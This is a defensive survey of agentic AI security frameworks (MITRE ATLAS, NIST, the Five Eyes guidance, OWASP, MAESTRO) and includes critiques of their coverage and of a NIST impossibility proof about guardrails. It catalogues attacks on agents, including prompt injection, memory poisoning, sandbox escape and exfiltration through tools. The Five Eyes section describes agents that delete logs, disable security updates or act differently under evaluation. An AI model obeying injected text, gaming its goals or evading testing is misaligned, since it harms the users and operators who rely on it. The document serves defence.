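Published totals for ATLAS differ, partly because it changes often and partly because sources count different things. MITRE's log for September 2025 lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques for the November 2025 release. For the May 2026 release, CyberDefenders gives 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives the same numbers of tactics and case studies but 170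 techniques, evidently because it includes sub-techniques. *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, which the security company Expel updated in August 2026, credits MITRE for its count of 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. By these figures, the number of techniques grew by about half between September 2025 and May 2026, and the number of case studies by nearly three quarters.

Version 20 of ATT&CK, the older catalogue, was released on 13 October 2026 and also includes prompt injection and the removal of data by AI agents, according to 三村 (2026) in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, an article on a Japanese security news site. A team that tracks only ATT&CK will therefore now find some of these attacks there.

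### The OpenClaw investigation

The first rapid report shows how MITRE turns events into ATLAS entries. It covers OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works across its user's own systems without continuous supervision. Users can extend OpenClaw with downloadable add-ons called skills. MITRE (2026) examined four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026 and published its findings on 9 February. The cases involved control interfaces left open to the internet, a poisoned skill, a flaw in OpenClaw's software and an indirect prompt injection. Security researchers found or demonstrated all four, and none was an attack by a criminal on a victim.

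MITRE's team matched what happened in each case to ATLAS tactics and techniques, then combined the results in one graph. The graph showed which techniques recurred and what tended to come before and after them. The team also identified seven new techniques. MITRE's table includes changes to an agent's configuration, which had been in ATLAS since September 2025, so MITRE overstates when it describes the techniques in the table as unique to OpenClaw.

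Sundar (2026) writes in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, his announcement of the report, that the team deduced "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". The idea comes from earlier work on ATT&CK. MITRE Engenuity and Picus Security define a choke point as a technique where many other techniques converge or diverge. If several attacks pass through the same technique, a defender can stop them all by blocking it.

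MITRE names three common techniques: direct and indirect prompt injection, use of an agent's tools, and changes to an agent's configuration. Four cases involving one product over ten days are weak evidence for a general pattern, and researchers chose which weaknesses to look for. Still, prompt injection and tool use would probably be chokepoints for most agents, because an outsider usually has to influence an agent through what it reads, and a model can affect the outside world only through its tools. There is less reason to expect the same of configuration changes, since some agents cannot alter their own settings.

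MITRE also proposes using maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". That seems doubtful for OpenClaw. Researchers had good reason to test it because it was popular, new and open to inspection, and the number of demonstrations partly reflects their interest.

### Agent techniques and their mitigations

The table groups the agent techniques by category. The maturity levels and most of the mitigations come from MITRE's OpenClaw report, and PromptRiskDB supplies the entry for tool abuse and some of the mitigations for data collection.

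| Attacker's aim | Category of technique | Maturity | Linked mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile content from websites, messages or public-facing applications | Demonstrated | Guardrails; limits on tool use after reading untrusted data; for websites, also agent permissions |
| Initial access | Compromised software or model from a supplier | Realized | Tool permissions for software; access control on stored models and data for models |
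| Execution | Prompt injection | Demonstrated | Guardrails; limits on tool use after reading untrusted data |
| Execution | Malicious links | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |
| Execution and privilege escalation | Abuse of an agent's tools | Demonstrated | Tool permissions; agent permissions; logging |
| Persistence | Poisoning of memory or of a conversation | Demonstrated | Guardrails; logging; memory hardening; segmentation; agent permissions |
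| Privilege escalation | Escape from a sandbox | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |
| Defence evasion | Changes to the agent's configuration | Demonstrated | Still under investigation |
| Credential access | Theft of credentials from tools or configuration | Demonstrated | Agent permissions; tool permissions |
| Collection | Gathering data through AI services and agent tools | Demonstrated | Human approval; tool permissions; agent permissions; logging |
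| Exfiltration | Sending data out through tools | Realized | Human approval; guardrails; limits on tool use after reading untrusted data |
| Impact | Destroying data through tools | Demonstrated | Tool permissions; guardrails; human approval; limits on tool use after reading untrusted data |

All nine tactics in MITRE's OpenClaw table come from ATT&CK. ATLAS adds two of its own: AI Model Access, which covers how much access the attacker has to the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as building a copy of the model to practise on. CyberDefenders argues that these two tactics justify having ATLAS. That may be true for attacks on a model, but an attacker may need only a way to put text in front of an agent to hijack it. For agents, ATLAS is more useful for the new techniques it lists under familiar tactics, which should make it easier for an existing security team to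 adopt.

The same few mitigations recur throughout the table. Guardrails filter and check a model's input and output, so unlike permissions, they depend on recognising a malicious instruction. In PromptRiskDB's copy, the mitigation for privileged agents amounts to least privilege, with access based on the agent's role or other attributes. Tool permissions instead give a tool the access rights of the user or agent that calls it. This works well when an employee gives the office assistant a task, but an email from the public comes with no access rights to pass on.

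Limiting tool use after an agent has read untrusted data is even harder for this assistant, because almost everything it reads is untrusted. A strict rule would stop it from answering customers. The company might let it reply but not change records.

Segmentation puts boundaries around tools and data sources, using methods such as sandboxes and rate limits, which OWASP also recommends. PromptRiskDB's *Segmentation of AI Agent Components* links segmentation to six techniques. Memory hardening protects what an agent stores. MITRE found that OpenClaw kept web pages, user commands and skill output in memory in the same form, with no trust levels or expiry date, so nothing marked a stranger's text as less reliable than the owner's.

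These links show where a mitigation should help but not how much. The usual wording, that a measure "can limit" what an attacker does, could mean that it stops nearly every attempt or only a few.

### Documented cases and new systems

The main strength of ATLAS is the evidence that each technique works. CyberDefenders notes that published research or a documented incident supports every one. A security team can therefore justify spending on a defence by pointing to a case, which is harder to do with a threat that a committee has reasoned out. ATLAS also gives teams shared names for techniques. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the technology consultancy Thoughtworks reports from experience that without a common vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

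The drawback is that a technique cannot enter the catalogue until someone has tried it and published the result. MITRE can now move quickly after that, and its OpenClaw report came out six days after the last case. But OpenClaw is open source, so outsiders could study it freely. An attack on a bank's internal agent may never become public, and the bank's lawyers may prefer to keep it private. MITRE has run a site for sharing AI incidents since September 2024 to reduce this problem, but the site depends on victims coming forward.

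A technique can have an entry in ATLAS but no linked defences. Five months after adding configuration changes to ATLAS, MITRE listed them among the most common techniques in the OpenClaw cases but still had no mitigation to link to them. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive measures, has the same gap for poisoned agent tools. MITRE defines the attack on the D3FEND page *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* but invites readers to contribute the information that would connect it to defences.

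ATLAS also has a much shorter record of real attackers than ATT&CK, its parent. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 182 groups and 61 campaigns in the October release of ATT&CK, which draws on years of investigating intrusions. ATLAS had 57 case studies in May, and some of those were exercises. A company whose agent resembles those in the case studies can learn much from them, but one building something new would do better to start with OWASP's questions about what the agent can do. It can then use ATLAS to check whether anyone has already attacked those capabilities.

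## How do NIST and national security agencies classify the threats and choose controls?

NIST classifies an attack by the kind of system it targets, when it happens, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker controls and knows. A company can classify an attack this way even when the attack has no OWASP number or ATLAS case study. The classification also narrows the choice of defences. For example, cleaning a model's training data does not stop a malicious email that arrives after training.

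The national cyber agencies take the perspective of an organisation that wants to use an agent. Their joint guidance of May 2026 describes five broad classes of risk and makes more than a hundred recommendations.

### NIST's five questions about an attack

NIST published an edition of its taxonomy in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025, restructuring the section on generative AI. The table applies the taxonomy's questions to an email that hijacks the office assistant.

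| Question | Categories | The hijacking email |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of system is it? | Predictive or generative AI | Generative |
| When does the attack happen? | During training or after deployment | After deployment |
| What does the attacker want? | To damage availability, integrity or privacy, or to misuse the model | To breach privacy, if the aim is another customer's record |
| What can the attacker control? | Training data, the model itself, queries to it, or material it reads | Material it reads |
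| What does the attacker know? | Everything about the model, nothing, or something in between | Probably little |

Predictive AI sorts or scores things, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. A company may well use both, with a spam filter screening emails before its office assistant reads them. A malicious email would then involve two attacks, one to get past the filter and one to hijack the assistant. The company could fix the filter and still have an assistant that follows instructions in emails from strangers.

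The stage of an attack largely determines who can prevent it. A company that buys a model cannot inspect all the text the model learned from, so it depends on the supplier to keep poisoned material out. But if the company trains the model further on its own old customer emails, it must check them itself, because they include messages from strangers.

Misuse differs from the other three goals because the attacker may be an ordinary user of the system. Someone who gets a chatbot to give forbidden instructions hasn't necessarily damaged the system or exposed anyone's records. An employee might misuse the office assistant by getting it to write something the company prohibits.

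When an agent reads public mail, an attacker's control over its input usually matters more than their knowledge of the system. An attacker can email the agent without having access to the model or knowing its design. Keeping the design secret is also weak protection if the agent replies, because each reply reveals something about how it behaves.

### Mitigations and their limits

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, includes the 2025 edition in its database of AI policies. According to its summary, NIST pairs each category of attack with mitigations and assesses their limitations. The table lists common examples of both for the main categories.

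| Attack | What the attacker does | Typical mitigations | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a predictive model misjudges it | Train on altered examples; prove mathematically that small changes have no effect | Lower accuracy on normal inputs; proofs are hard to extend to large models |
| Poisoning | Plants bad examples in training data | Screen the data; use training methods that tolerate some bad examples | Well-made bad examples look normal |
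| Privacy attacks | Recovers training data, or works out whether someone's record was in it | Add calculated noise during training | More noise makes the model less accurate |
| Supply chain attacks | Tampers with a model, dataset or software component | Verify signatures and origins | A valid signature cannot show that the original was safe |
| Direct prompt injection and misuse | Types requests that get around the model's rules | Safety training; filters on input and output | New wordings can get through |
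| Indirect prompt injection | Plants instructions in material the model reads | Train the model to rank instructions by source; filter content; limit permissions | Ranking and filtering still fail sometimes |

Some of these mitigations are easy to overestimate. The noise in the third row is the basis of differential privacy, which keeps a model almost the same whether or not any one person's record was in the training data. It offers a mathematical guarantee, which is rare in AI security, but the guarantee covers only the training data. The office assistant also fetches customer records from a database while it works, so it could still send one customer's address to another.

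The last row matters most for agents. In January, NIST published a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, asking the public how to secure AI agents. The notice mentions hijacking experiments by NIST staff and separates established practices from newer ones. The established practices are least privilege and zero trust, a design that never approves a request just because it comes from inside the company's network. The newer ones include instruction hierarchies, which rank the operator's instructions above text from elsewhere, and designs that use trusted models.

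One such design for the office assistant would use two models. The first reads the customer's email but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with an order number and a type of question. The second receives the form, looks up the order and writes the reply without seeing the email. This prevents an attacker from putting arbitrary text in front of the model that has the tools. A malicious email might still make the first model enter the wrong order number, so the system needs to check that the order belongs to the sender. The design also makes the assistant less flexible, because it can't handle questions that the form doesn't cover.

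### What the 2026 draft changes

The 2025 edition covers agent security as one topic within its part on generative AI. The draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, shifts the focus to agents and, according to NIST, adds an index of attacks on them alongside the general index. It keeps the broader hierarchy of system types, stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, said the index introduced in 2025 lets people refer to a specific attack or mitigation, which helps companies build products that check compliance and helps universities plan courses. He said it also prepares the taxonomy for use by other software. With a separate index for agents, a buyer could require a supplier to test against particular attacks on agents, instead of asking for protection against prompt injection in general.

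A second index could also give the same attack several numbers, as OWASP's three lists already do. Indirect prompt injection, for example, affects both a chatbot that summarises web pages and an agent that can send email, so it could be listed in both indexes. Clear cross-references would help.

NIST can still change the draft's names and numbers after comments close on 18 December. Companies can use the draft to look for threats they have missed, but should probably wait for the final version before writing its numbers into contracts. The draft is also hard to find by searching for "agent", because the catalogue entry by Vassilev and colleagues lists "large language model" and "chatbot" as keywords but not "agent", and the abstract doesn't mention agents.

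### Control overlays for agents

Companies can use a taxonomy of attacks to identify threats, but auditors need requirements. NIST's main catalogue of requirements is SP 800-53, which lists security and privacy controls for information systems. US federal agencies use it, and many companies use it voluntarily. Because the controls have to fit everything from payroll systems to satellites, their wording is general and organisations have to fill in many details themselves.

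An overlay does some of that work in advance by setting details and explaining how to apply each control to one type of system. For example, control AC-6 requires least privilege for users and for processes that act for them. An overlay for single agents could explain that this covers the account each tool uses. An auditor would then check that the office assistant's database account can open only the record needed for the current email.

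In a system with several agents, the coordinating agent might be allowed to assign refunds and the refund agent to pay them. The overlay would also have to specify whether the coordinator can give the mail-sorting agent permission to pay refunds, and it might require the agents to verify each other's messages.

These examples are hypothetical because NIST has not yet released an overlay for agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, multi-agent systems and controls for developers. Only the predictive use case has draft text, an annotated outline from January 2026 that NIST prepared for a workshop. NIST collected comments on the outline until 13 February for a first public draft. The agent overlays had been planned since the project's concept paper in August 2025, but they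 still had no draft when NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026.

That update also renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence". Readers may confuse this "SI" with the one in SP 800-53, which is the code for system and information integrity. Control SI-4, for example, covers the monitoring of any system, with or without AI.

There is clear demand for the missing overlays. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews the responses to NIST's January notice and lists an overlay or profile for agents among the most frequent requests. Respondents also often asked for:

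- an enforcement layer that applies rules in ordinary code, so that the same action always gets the same decision
- separate identities for agents, with narrow credentials
- least privilege for tools and code execution
- monitoring while agents run, with a way to undo their actions
- human oversight that depends on the level of risk
- standard expectations for how thoroughly to evaluate an agent

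The measures on this list are typical of OWASP's playbooks. The respondents seem to agree on them and want NIST to turn them into something an auditor can check. Until NIST does, a company can apply the general catalogue to its agents, but it has to interpret the controls itself, and two auditors may reasonably disagree about the result.

### Why an agent should have its own identity

NIST is working on agent identity separately. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second post in a NIST series that also covers authentication (establishing who is making a request) and authorisation (deciding what they may do).

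Agents complicate both because they act on behalf of people. If an employee asks the office assistant to change a delivery address, the database could attribute the change to the employee, the assistant or a general machine account. Many companies already have machine accounts, so the last option is the easiest to set up, but it is also the least useful. If the refund agent shares the account, the database can't give the two agents different permissions or show which of them made a change. Shutting down one agent's access would also shut down the other's.

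*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, gives the most detailed official advice on the subject. It recommends building each agent as a distinct principal, meaning a party with its own identity and its own cryptographic keys or certificates. It also recommends that the company keep a registry that ties each identity to an approved role, regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed.

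With this arrangement, a request from the office assistant to open a customer record might go as follows:

1. The assistant's software proves its identity with the assistant's own key.
2. A central policy service checks that the assistant is in the registry and that its role permits this action on this record.
3. The service issues a credential that works for this job and expires when the job is done.
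4. The database returns the record, and the log shows which agent opened it, with which tool and when.

The check in step 2 happens for every request because an agent can be compromised after it is first approved. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent receives broad access when it starts, and that access is not checked again. An attacker who later compromises one of the agent's components can use account functions that should have required new approval, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

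A separate identity doesn't prevent hijacking, and a hijacked assistant still has the right key, so it passes step 1. The agencies warn that actions under a trusted agent's identity produce audit logs that look legitimate, which can delay detection. The log therefore needs to show why the agent acted as well as which agent it was. When one agent delegates work to another, the agencies want a recorded chain of grants, each with an expiry time. For the office assistant, recording the email that prompted each request would similarly let an investigator see that a message from one customer had led the assistant to open another customer's record.

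### The Five Eyes guidance

CISA (2026) released the joint guidance on 1 May with other agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA and the NSA both took part for the US.

The agencies divide agent risks into five classes and illustrate each with a scenario. They group controls by whether a company is designing, developing, deploying or operating the agent. Because the risks and controls are grouped differently, we matched them in the last column of the table by comparing their descriptions.

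| Class of risk | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario | Controls that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or an attacker takes over its identity | An attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments | Minimum permissions; short-lived credentials; a separate identity for each agent |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the system up insecurely | A support agent relies on old access decisions, and an attacker moves on to billing and refunds | Fresh checks on every request; separation between agents; vetting of outside components |
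| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, deceives people or follows an attacker | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs at the request of a malicious insider | Explicit prohibitions; adversarial testing; human approval for high-impact actions |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents hand tasks back and forth until resources run short, then trust false output and pick a malicious tool | Limits on resource use; isolation; checks on tool responses; authenticated messages |
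| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an outcome | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one was at fault | Unified logs; records of tools and sources; named people responsible for errors |

The classes overlap, as the update agent shows. The agencies treat its case as a behaviour risk because it did something harmful that a user asked for. But it could delete the logs only because it had broad write access, and it never checked that the user belonged to the IT group allowed to make such requests. Better training might teach the agent to refuse, but removing its access to the logs would work even if the training failed. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

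Behaviour, the broadest class, covers both prompt injection and agents that find loopholes in their goals without any attacker. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. The class also includes agents that behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, which makes testing before deployment less reliable.

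The agencies' guidance calls for comprehensive logs of tool calls, memory use, reasoning and decisions, along with methods to store them efficiently. The agencies also recognize that more logs alone don't ensure accountability. Agents produce long chains of reasoning and a lot of repetitive text, so a complete log can be too large and unstructured to be much use, and tools may act outside the part of the system that the company monitors. A small company would probably have to choose what to log. Recording each tool call with its source and result seems a better place to start than recording the complete reasoning, since the tool calls are what affect customers.

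The agencies say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They suggest ranking actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that need approval are resetting a system, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. If a company applied the last example literally, a person would have to approve every reply from the office assistant, whose whole job is sending email.

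The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. By this standard, the office assistant shouldn't handle customer records yet. The company could start by having it answer questions about opening hours and delivery times, then extend its access in stages if it performs well. The drawback is that agents may save the most work on sensitive and complicated tasks.

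The guidance is less useful for setting priorities. It stresses least privilege but gives its many other recommendations roughly equal weight, listing identity checks at every request alongside advice to improve staff knowledge of AI. It also describes OWASP's LLM list and ATLAS as focused on language model vulnerabilities and therefore likely to miss some threats to agents. That was already out of date for ATLAS, which had been adding agent techniques since September 2025. OWASP had also published a separate list for agents, which the guidance includes in its further reading.

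In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate agents.

### What NIST's proof says about fixed safeguards

Many of these controls depend on recognising harmful text. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) examines whether a fixed set of such safeguards could be complete. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make an AI system break its rules.

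The proof adapts a result in logic from 1931, when Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent, finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement if the rules can express basic arithmetic. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

He begins with an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its operator has a policy that blocks certain prompts. The safeguards act as a checker, which receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts them only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The argument then runs as follows:

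1. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because anyone can make a harmful prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
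3. Now imagine a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It stops and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This search program is short. Only the number *n* changes, and writing it down takes about log₂ *n* bits. For *n* equal to one million, that is about 20 bits, plus a fixed amount for the rest of the program. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is much shorter than *n* bits.
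5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* bits would have produced a prompt that supposedly no such program can produce. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Real systems have a context window, a limit on how much text they can take in at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for this case. It assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are potentially harmful prompts, and that every program needed to output a prompt within the window is available. He also points out that the windows allow too many prompts for any organisation to test them all.

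Vassilev concludes from these theorems that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. NIST states just as categorically in its announcement that, whatever rules a developer sets, some prompt will make the system ignore them.

The proof does not establish this conclusion. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. The theorem also applies to the checker of a system that refuses every prompt, yet no harmful prompt gets through that system. Such a system would be useless, but usefulness is not part of the theorem. If the window is finite and the policy gives a definite answer for each prompt, a complete list of forbidden prompts could exist in principle, but it would be far too long to write or check.

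Vassilev's other arguments better support the practical conclusion that we shouldn't expect perfect filters for any system that has to remain useful. Human language is ambiguous, so the same request can have an innocent and a harmful reading. Attackers can express the same intention in a practically unlimited number of ways, while a policy has a limited number of rules. He also cites tests in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. The NCSC's explanation of why models confuse data and instructions supports the same conclusion.

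Even if there is always some prompt that gets past the filters, an attacker may not be able to do anything with it. Vassilev counts approval workflows and other limits on actions as guardrails, but some of these, such as a database account that can open only one record, don't depend on evaluating prompts. The impossibility argument therefore applies much more strongly to filters than to permissions.

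### The case for continuous updating

NIST uses the result to argue against what it calls a "one and done" model of security, in which a company tests its safeguards, installs them and moves on. If every fixed set of safeguards has gaps, security depends on whether the defender or an attacker finds them first, and attackers can keep looking after the company has stopped.

The proof gives no method for finding a successful prompt, so attackers still have to search for one, and defenders may find it first. When a company's testers do, they can update the safeguards against it, and attacks that worked before may fail. The updated safeguards are still finite, so attackers can search again for a prompt that gets past them.

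Vassilev recommends that red teams keep looking for new adversarial prompts, developers keep updating the guardrails against what the red teams find, and operators limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers to find. He compares successful prompts to zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the defender doesn't yet know about. In traditional software, finding and using such flaws has often taken the resources of a government.

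Whether the comparison will hold depends on how many variations of an attack each update blocks. Blocking many would force attackers to start almost from scratch and raise their costs, but if an update blocks only a particular wording, they can change a few words and try again. Vassilev stresses how many ways there are to phrase the same request, which suggests that filter updates alone may not raise attackers' costs much. NIST's announcement gives no figures for what either side spends.

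Limiting damage is a safer choice because it helps even when attackers are ahead. The office assistant's company may have to wait for its supplier to improve the model or its filters, but it can restrict the database account's access itself, watch for unusual requests, keep a clean copy of the assistant's memory and practise revoking its credentials. The Five Eyes agencies took a similar position a month before NIST's announcement, without relying on the proof. They advise organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

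## Do the taxonomies agree, and what do they leave out?

OWASP, MITRE and NIST recommend much the same defences for an AI agent, but they classify attacks differently, so one event can have a single label under one scheme and three under another. This hardly matters to a company that only wants to protect its agent, but it matters more to anyone who wants to count incidents, compare products or work out what a framework has missed.

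### One hostile email under three schemes

Suppose a stranger's email makes the office assistant open another customer's record and send it to the stranger.

| Scheme | Labels | Main mitigations | What the labels add |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Goal manipulation (T6) and tool misuse (T2), or ASI01 and ASI02 in the agentic Top 10 | Treat incoming text as untrusted; narrow the tools' permissions; limit where data can go | The assistant did nothing its permissions forbade |
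| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection; collection of data through the agent's tools; exfiltration through a tool | Guardrails; human approval; limits on tool use after reading untrusted data | The steps of the attack, each of which a defender can look for |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection against privacy, after deployment | Train the model to rank instructions by source; filter content; limit permissions | What the attacker wanted and had to control |

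NIST's label also depends on the attacker's aim. If the same kind of email had made the assistant quote false delivery dates, NIST would class it as an attack on integrity, while the first ATLAS label would stay the same.

None of these labels says how bad the leak was. One delivery address and ten thousand medical files would get the same ones.

The three schemes recommend largely the same defences. A company that followed any of them would restrict what the assistant can open and check what it sends. But this email counts as one attack under NIST's scheme, two entries in OWASP's agentic Top 10 and three techniques in ATLAS, so incident totals from organisations that use different schemes are not comparable.

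### A comparison of sixteen frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) tries to measure what the frameworks leave out. It responds to NIST's January request for advice on securing agents.

The team began with an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. A generative model then proposed about 1,700 threats to the parts of these systems, and had to explain why each one differed from the threats already known for a single model. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the proposals, and the team revised or removed any that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. The final taxonomy has 193 main items in nine categories.

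The team scored sixteen frameworks on every item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. A framework "covers" an item if it scores at least 2. The table shows the top four.

| Framework | Items covered | Items with a direct mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
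| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two Amazon Web Services staff | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the team scored together with NIST's taxonomy of attacks, covers 48.7%. Ethical guidelines from the US Defense Innovation Unit scored lowest, at 6.2%.

OWASP's documents cover 126 of the 193 items but offer a specific mitigation for only 28. For the other 98, readers have to work out how general advice applies.

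Non-determinism is the category covered least well, with a mean score of 1.23 across all sixteen frameworks. Non-determinism means an agent can behave differently when given the same input twice, so passing a test once does not guarantee it will pass again. Data leakage (1.34) and the exploitation of trust between agents (1.37) have the next lowest scores. Memory poisoning has the best coverage, but its mean is only 1.58.

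The low score for data leakage is less worrying for the office assistant than it sounds, because the worst-covered items in that category have little to do with email. They include leaks through graphics processor memory and through the timing of a planning algorithm. Of the five items that no framework covers, three concern two specialised planning methods that an ordinary customer service agent would have no reason to use, and another is a catch-all for "other" trust risks.

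Nguyen and colleagues also say in the abstract that no framework covers a majority of any category, but their results contradict this. OWASP averages 2.16 across the 19 items on identity and provenance. Even if every item it covered had the top score of 3, OWASP would have to cover at least 11 of the 19 to reach that average. They may have meant that the sixteen frameworks as a group do not cover any category well, which their figures support.

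### What a score of documents can show

These percentages depend on choices that another team could reasonably make differently. Every item has equal weight, and the injection category has 7 of the 193 items, while non-determinism has 34. A framework could therefore omit the injection category, which covers the risk OWASP ranks first for language model applications, and lose less than four percentage points. The paper doesn't report who scored the frameworks or whether a second person would have given the same scores.

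The comparison is also out of date for ATLAS, because the team scored the spring 2025 release and MITRE added most of the agent techniques later. ATLAS also gained a command-and-control tactic in November 2025, according to the security vendor Akto.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) is a narrower study that compares twelve defences against seven categories of threat to agents that use the Model Context Protocol. No defence covers more than 34% of the threats, and OWASP's guidance covers 17%. The least defended category is data leakage between servers, where information that an agent fetched from one connected service ends up in another. OWASP's 17% here is compatible with its 65% in the broader study because the two studies used different threats, so neither figure means much without its list of threats.

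Even a perfect score would show only that a document contains relevant advice. A company's protection also depends on whether it follows the advice, whether the advice works, and what software it runs. *AgentCanary* (2026) tested the effect of software by running eight models on the same security tasks, with the same judge, in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). Changing the framework shifted a model's security score by up to 15 points, and no framework was best for every model. Two companies that follow the same OWASP document and buy the same model could therefore have noticeably different protection if they use different frameworks.

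A coverage score is still useful for choosing what to read. A team that relies on ATLAS, for example, could use the comparison to find topics that need a second source. The score doesn't estimate how many attacks the team would stop.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

Ken Huang introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in February 2025 at the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security. The scheme starts from how a system is built. A team divides its system into seven layers and asks what could go wrong in each. The examples below apply the layers to the office assistant.

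| Layer | What it contains | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The language model | The model obeys an instruction in a customer's email |
| Data operations | Databases, stored documents and memory | A false refund policy enters the assistant's memory |
| Agent framework | The software that runs the model and its tools | A bug sends the right reply to the wrong customer |
| Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and networks | An intruder takes over the server |
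| Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | The logs omit outgoing mail, so nobody notices a leak |
| Security and compliance | Controls that apply to all the other layers | Someone switches off the rule that blocks personal data |
| Agent ecosystem | Users, other agents and outside services | A fake refund agent receives customers' requests |

The team then looks for threats that cross layers, ranks all the threats by likelihood and impact, and plans mitigations. The hostile email is a cross-layer threat that works because the model follows the instruction, the database account opens too many records, and the monitoring misses the result. Fixing any of these would help, and different people may be responsible for them. The layers therefore make it convenient to divide work between a company and its suppliers, although a company that buys the whole agent as a service may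 be unable to inspect most of the layers.

STRIDE, an older method, sorts threats to a system's components and data flows into six types, such as spoofing and tampering. MAESTRO focuses more on agents and how they interact. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, provides some evidence that MAESTRO may find threats STRIDE misses. Its catalogue, built with MAESTRO, has 48 threats. An automated STRIDE tool fully or partly matched 32 of them and missed 16. Two practitioners who had built multi-agent systems checked those 16 and agreed that 15 were distinct.

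The test somewhat favours MAESTRO, because it used MAESTRO's own catalogue as the standard and ran the STRIDE tool only once on each architecture, when further runs might have found more. STRIDE still recovered two thirds of the catalogue, so a team that already uses STRIDE has a good start and could add MAESTRO's questions about agents.

OWASP uses MAESTRO in its guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems, so the two aren't really rivals. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes threats that the guide missed. Some arise when agents that are each safe alone produce a harmful result together. For instance, one agent may sway another through a confident tone, without any injected instruction. Agents may also confuse messages from agents with different roles.

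Defences can cause trouble too. A company might have software paraphrase the messages between its agents to stop them passing hidden signals, but the paraphrase may lose context that the receiving agent needs. A layer-by-layer review could easily miss this, since the paraphrasing software and the agents would each work as designed.

### Microsoft and Cisco add safety failures

Microsoft's AI Red Team published its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse. The safety failures include harms that need no attacker, such as when an agent serving several users treats some of them unfairly. Nguyen and colleagues cite one of the security examples, in which poisoned memory makes an agent add a hidden recipient to every email it sends. This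 would be worse for the office assistant than a single leak, because the leaks would continue after the original message was gone.

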